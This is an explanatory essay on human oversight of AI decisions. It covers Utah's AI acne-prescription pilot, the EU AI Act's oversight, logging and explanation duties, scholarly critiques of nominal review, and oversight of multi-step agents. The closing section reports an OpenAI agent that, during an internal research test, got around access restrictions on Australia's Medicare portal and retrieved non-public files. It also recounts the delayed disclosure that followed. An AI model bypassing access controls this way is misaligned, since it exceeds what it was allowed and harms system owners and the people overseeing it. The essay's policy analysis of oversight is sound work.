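A larger sample still does little for the patients outside it. If 10 out of 1,000 patients get the wrong treatment and a physician reads 100 files, she will find one of the ten on average. The other nine have to notice the problem themselves. Nolla asks patients every week how they are doing, passes those who don't improve to a clinician, and lets anyone ask for a physician at any hour at no extra cost. These safeguards are useful, but a patient whose rash isn't acne may conclude that the cream works slowly.

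The office could help these patients by requiring Nolla to search its earlier cases whenever a sampled one turns out to be wrong. If the software misread a certain kind of photograph, the company can find everyone with similar photographs and have a physician review their cases. An error found in the sample would then lead to treatment for patients outside the sample, as well as better software for later patients.

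The trade may still be good for the patients. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* cites Nolla's figures that Utahns wait 61 days on average to see a dermatologist and that 11 counties have no dermatologist. A visit typically costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Many people with acne would otherwise get no prescription. But reviewing prescriptions can't show whether patients do better than they would have without the app. That would take a comparison group, like the one in Dane County.

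### Whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription carries the name and licence of a supervising physician, even if no physician has read it. Cigna's doctors have also signed decisions without opening the file, but the Utah arrangement is more honest because a pharmacist can see from the record that AI started the prescription (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

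Patients keep the right to sue for malpractice. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its user contracts to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system. Nolla must also insure itself against such claims or set aside its own funds to cover them.

It is less clear what a patient would have to prove. A malpractice claim usually depends on whether a professional took reasonable care, and the physician could respond that the state had agreed she did not have to read the file. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She was discussing the renewal pilot, and she finds its contract unclear about what Doctronic would owe an injured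 patient.

The physician's licence may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. The office says the standards for licensed professionals are untouched, but according to Holland & Knight, the state has agreed not to enforce some rules on unprofessional conduct against certain clinicians who work with Nolla, as long as they stay within the agreement. The physician can still answer for the list of drugs, the hard stops and the response to a bad sample, which is a more realistic duty than answering for prescriptions she never saw. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has proposed licensing the AI itself, which would let a regulator suspend its licence as it can a doctor's.

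### Who decides the next step

Utah changed how it approves such pilots after the dispute over Doctronic. The medical board now has a working group that comments on proposals, and Nolla met with the board before receiving permission. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay. This oversight matters because Nolla has a financial reason to finish the early stages quickly. A $4.99 monthly subscription can hardly pay for two physicians to examine every case.

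John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, still objects. He told Fortune (2026) in January that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", and he doubts that AI acting alone can meet the standards for doctors. Boyd points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of staff. He told KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that acne was a good choice because it is common and "comparatively low risk".

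Mello worries more about what comes next, since officials who approve one use of AI often end up accepting much more than they planned. Utah moved from renewals to new prescriptions within a year, and Doctronic's published results covered only cases that physicians had also reviewed. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its medical adviser hopes to treat acne from the age of 13. The company's record with adults would be weak evidence for either change, because 13-year-olds' skin and the risks of birth control pills are both new to the system. The count of cases without errors should therefore restart from zero.

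## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use, although the amount of oversight may vary with the danger. Utah lets physicians step back from an AI system once it has built up a good record, but the Act has no such provision.

This duty differs from the review that Uber said its staff in Kraków had carried out. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in a particular decision, whereas the AI Act requires someone who can watch the system, reject its results and stop it. One overseer may be responsible for thousands of decisions without approving any of them individually.

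### Which systems need an overseer

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are put to listed uses, such as deciding on public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, sorting job applications, allocating work or estimating whether someone will reoffend. It also treats AI in regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, as high-risk. SCHUFA's score and COMPAS would probably fall under the listed uses if they were new today. Horizon and the Robodebt program would probably fall outside the Act, because it covers only software that infers how to produce its results, and both followed rules that people had written.

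Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. This is a clear improvement on Article 22 of the GDPR and the Californian rules, which give companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer and call the result a human decision.

A company can still argue that its system does too minor a job to count as high-risk. It must document its reasons, and the authorities can reject them and fine a company that used the exemption to avoid the rules, as the Commission explained to member states in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

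### What the overseer must be able to do

The duty begins with the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires the provider to make effective oversight possible. The provider can build the means into the system or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, what to set up. For example, a benefits agency is a deployer if it buys a model that flags claims for refusal and puts an official in charge of it.

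The provider must enable the person overseeing the model to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. For example, the provider might tell her that the model makes twice as many mistakes about people with irregular pay, or warn her when a database starts returning zeros. Call screeners in Allegheny County had to work around that fault without any warning.

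She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest requirement, since she can know about the bias and still accept every flag. On a literal reading, a warning on the login screen might be enough. A more careful provider would make her record her own view of a claim before the flag appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which gives providers who want satisfied customers a reason to leave them out.

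The official must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80 per cent chance of fraud, or it could mean that the claim looks more suspicious than 80 per cent of the others. In the second case, if 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, at least 90 per cent of those scoring 80 or more are honest. An official who mistakes this ranking for a probability will refuse many honest claims.

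Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse any result, or decide not to use the system in a given case. The Act does not set a minimum time for reviewing each case, and Article 14 does not address how managers may react to an overseer who often uses these powers.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or press a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is easier to define for a machine with moving parts than for a benefits office, where it depends on what happens to the claims in the queue. If payments stop along with the software, she will hesitate to press the button because doing so hurts everyone who was about to be paid. The agency and the provider therefore need to agree beforehand on what happens after a stop, for example that existing payments continue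 while staff take over new claims.

All these abilities are owed only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has some room to decide how far to go.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although authorities in these areas are the most likely to detain someone because of a match.

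The value of a second checker depends on whether she makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and the first checker wrongly accepts 20. If the second checker's mistakes had nothing to do with the first's, only about four would get past both. But if 15 of the 20 look so much like the suspect that anyone would accept them, she will accept those 15 too. She would do more good by checking something other than the face, such as where the person was that day.

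### The people the deployer appoints

Good design is useless without a suitable person to oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European guidance on Article 22 also mentions competence and authority, and Cigna's medical directors had both. "Support" is more promising, because a regulator could interpret it to include enough time per case. But the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and an agency that assigns 50,000 claims to one trained official will rely on that freedom.

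Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend it. This duty is meant to prevent conduct like that of Idaho's officials, who kept using a budget tool they knew gave some participants too little.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could help establish whether the software acted before anyone opened the file, but six months is short. CK spent years in court over her phone contract. If an applicant waits until autumn to challenge a refusal from January, the deployer may already have deleted them.

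Deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This does not give those people a right to have the overseer look at their case. The woman with the April wages could complain to the regulator, which can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but she would still have to appeal or rely on the GDPR to have her claim reopened.

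### The right to an explanation

The Act also gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. Under Article 86, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system for one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, other than critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

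The right to an explanation under Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. This could help someone like the fourth Uber driver, who lost his right to an explanation under the GDPR because Uber had interviewed him. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so borrowers will mostly use the GDPR or the new consumer credit rules. Job applicants and benefit claimants have more to gain from it when a person formally decides their cases.

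People who use the AI Act's right to explanation may not gain much. A rejected applicant could learn that software ranked her 48th out of 60 and that the manager read only the first 20 files, which would tell her the system's role. It is unclear whether the "main elements" of the decision include the reason for her rank, and the employer may not know that reason because the vendor built the model. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR the same way in the Dun & Bradstreet case. AlgoSoc expects the right to have a limited practical effect, since it is secondary to its GDPR counterpart and covers only high-risk systems.

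### When the rules apply

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, AI within regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
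| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in practice |

Article 86 has one date for formal application and a later one for practical effect because of its place in the Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, kept the general date. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Commission concluded in its slides on the original proposal that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The final text postponed the same sections, so this reasoning still holds. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, which is already public. The slides do not bind a court, but the Commission's reading is more natural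 because the list takes its legal effect from the postponed rules.

A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy by November 2027 may keep selling the unchanged system for years. This gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged, including designs that are hard to oversee. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A welfare agency could therefore run an exempt system until then without an overseer of the kind the Act describes.

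### Standards and guidance

Article 14 does not specify how many mistakes an effective overseer should catch. The Act leaves such details to voluntary technical standards, but if the EU has formally recognised a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the rules it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) were so far behind schedule that they decided to skip the usual final vote on some AI standards if the public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation are then held over for the next version.

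The standard on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its own work, came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The standard on human oversight was still a draft then. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for comment until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and as not specific to any sector. The standard will therefore probably deal more with the design of the screen than with the caseload of the person using it.

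The draft standard costs from €105.20, which is a greater burden for a claimant who wants to know what the overseer of her case should have been able to do than for a vendor. People in Idaho had a similar complaint when they were refused the manual for their state's new assessment tool. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the public interest required the Commission to release certain harmonised standards on toy safety. That ruling should help anyone who asks for the AI standards once they are part of EU law.

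The Commission's guidance is late as well. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the draft on which systems are high-risk appeared on 19 May 2026, after a February deadline. In July, FPF still listed the final version as due. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* announced further guidelines for 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already issued its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

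### Overseers who cannot oversee

Several scholars doubt that better guidance would be enough. *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion*, which the Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu wrote in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the Act, found that EU policy recommended human oversight despite well-known limits on people's control of complex systems. Koulu argued that lawyers like human oversight because organisations can easily introduce it and outsiders can easily see that it exists. It risks becoming a formality that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

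The legislators partly accounted for this by naming automation bias in Article 14. But they responded to it by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, which is close to the formality Koulu had in mind.

Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use tools that would otherwise look too unreliable. *Loomis* fits this argument well, because the justices allowed a tool that nobody had validated for Wisconsin and relied on judges to correct it. Green also argues that oversight spreads the blame, since the vendor can say that its tool only advises and the agency can say that an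 official decides.

The experiments support the view that oversight works under particular conditions, most of which Article 14 does not require. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and finds no evidence that oversight works. That is too strong, because the call screeners in Allegheny County and the commissioner in Dane County both improved on their tools in some respects.

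An official who stays in an automated process may be worse off than if she had been left out, because she can be blamed for its failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". She takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who seldom flew by hand at that height, lost control. Much of the public account focused on their errors.

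In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road, but prosecutors said she was streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had earlier found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. If the prosecutors' account is right, Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which was to wait for a rare failure in a machine that usually works.

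The Act partly answers Elish's objection, because it puts the duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the overseer personally. An employer that appoints an overseer without giving her the necessary support breaks the law. However, nothing in the Act prevents that employer from disciplining or dismissing her, whereas the Platform Work Directive protects staff from dismissal for overriding the software.

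### Trustworthy or merely acceptable

These duties rest on the idea of trustworthy AI. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements for it. The AI Act, adopted later, includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in its stated purpose but does not define the term.

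Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act in effect equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act's text supports them, since Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". For most listed uses the provider makes this judgement itself, because outside assessment bodies have a role only in biometric uses.

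People can judge a system's risk acceptable even if the system doesn't deserve trust. Suppose a model checks 100,000 benefit claims and wrongly stops 1 per cent of them. The vendor and the agency may find this acceptable, and perhaps a parliament would too. But the 1,000 people left without money that month bear all the risk and took no part in judging it. Whether the system deserves their trust also depends on things like how quickly somebody corrects the mistakes and whether the errors fall mostly on one group.

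Laux and his colleagues also think that the EU overstates what it can do, because research on trust gives little reason to expect that certified risk levels will make citizens trust AI in public services. People may distrust a good system, or rely on a bad one because it carries a mark of conformity.

A fair defence of using risk as a measure is that regulators can inspect error rates, logs and training records, but not trustworthiness. This is a weaker defence of the word "trustworthy", which suggests to the public that someone has settled whether a system deserves trust, when in most cases the provider alone has judged this.

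### Testing the overseer

Most of these critics want to keep people in the process. Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes treating overseers as democracies treat officials, under constitutions that assume they will make mistakes and face temptation. Overseers should have to justify what they do, decide together where possible, hold their posts for limited periods and answer to courts. He also distinguishes oversight that a decision requires, such as a doctor's signature on a denial, from oversight that corrects a decision already made. The first kind needs protection against haste, and the second needs a way to find the cases that went wrong.

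Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and shows the screener at once whether she noticed. A provider could build the same kind of test into its product as one of its Article 14 measures, by planting errors in closed files. The test lets the agency measure how many planted errors a reviewer catches, and it keeps the reviewer alert because she sees errors more often. But a reviewer can learn to recognise planted cases, and they contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

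A clinician whose employer profits from refusals, as in the WISeR pilot, is under pressure to refuse even if she understands the software well. Independent reviewers paid by a tribunal or regulator do not face that pressure, but they cost more and know the files less well.

Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and to produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve the plan. Such evidence can be obtained. Dane County ran a randomised trial in a working court, and Utah collects results before each reduction in review, though it examines how often physicians agree with the software, not whether they catch its mistakes.

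Huq would probably object that nobody demands such proof from human officials, and that a long approval process leaves people with slow or biased human decisions in the meantime. This objection is strongest where the existing service is poor. It does not apply when an agency defends a weak tool by claiming that a person will correct it, because the agency can reasonably be asked to support its own claim.

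The Act requires much less than Green proposes. A provider must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, but no article requires a trial with real overseers before the system goes into use. The standard on human oversight could still add such a trial.

### Agents that take many steps

Article 14 fits best where software presents a result and a person accepts or rejects it. It fits less well with an AI agent, which pursues a goal through a long series of actions, such as searching, writing to people and filling in forms. The European Commission's preliminary view, published on its AI Act help pages, is that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. On that view, an agent is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that creates its own agent to sift CVs becomes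 a provider, so an ordinary employer could take on the design duties of Article 14.

Suppose such an agent handles 300 applications. It reads each CV, checks qualifications online, emails applicants about missing documents, drops those who do not answer and gives the manager a list of ten. She can override the list, but she reviews only this last step, after the agent has already rejected the other applicants. If the agent sent 40 of the emails to mistyped addresses and dropped those applicants for not answering, she could not see that from the list.

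Small error rates also add up. If the agent takes 40 steps per application and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of handling an application without a mistake is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. Reviewing every step would mean 12,000 approvals. At 20 seconds each, these would take about 67 hours, and she would soon be approving steps as fast as Cigna's doctors.

The employer could instead require approval only for steps that harm someone or are hard to undo, which here means rejections. A list of 40 people marked "no reply" would probably make the overseer suspicious. This is closer to what Article 14 intends, but it works only if the designer has foreseen which steps matter and the agent stops where it should. The Act's preamble suggests that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in limits they cannot override, and for agents this may matter more than anything the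 overseer does.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. After failing to obtain non-public data from another health body, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal denied it some information, the agent found a way around the restriction and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

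Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what from papers tabled in parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered the portal.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past activity covering billions of runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later.
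- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it.
- On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

The AI Act would probably not have required an overseer even if the incident had happened in Europe, because research on health spending is not a listed use and the agent made no decision about a person. The incident is still a fair test of what Article 14 requires of an overseer. The agent produced no recommendation for anyone to override. A stop button would have helped only someone who was watching at the time, and OpenAI did not find the intrusion for weeks. The portal's owners did not notice the agent's mistake either, and may not have been able to. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

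OpenAI attributed the four weeks between its record and its email to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI otherwise answered through a spokesperson. The government had to explain its own nine days in more detail because Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence and the minister released almost 100 pages of it.

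The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should enforce the existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Those laws were written with human intruders in mind. The basic Australian offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".
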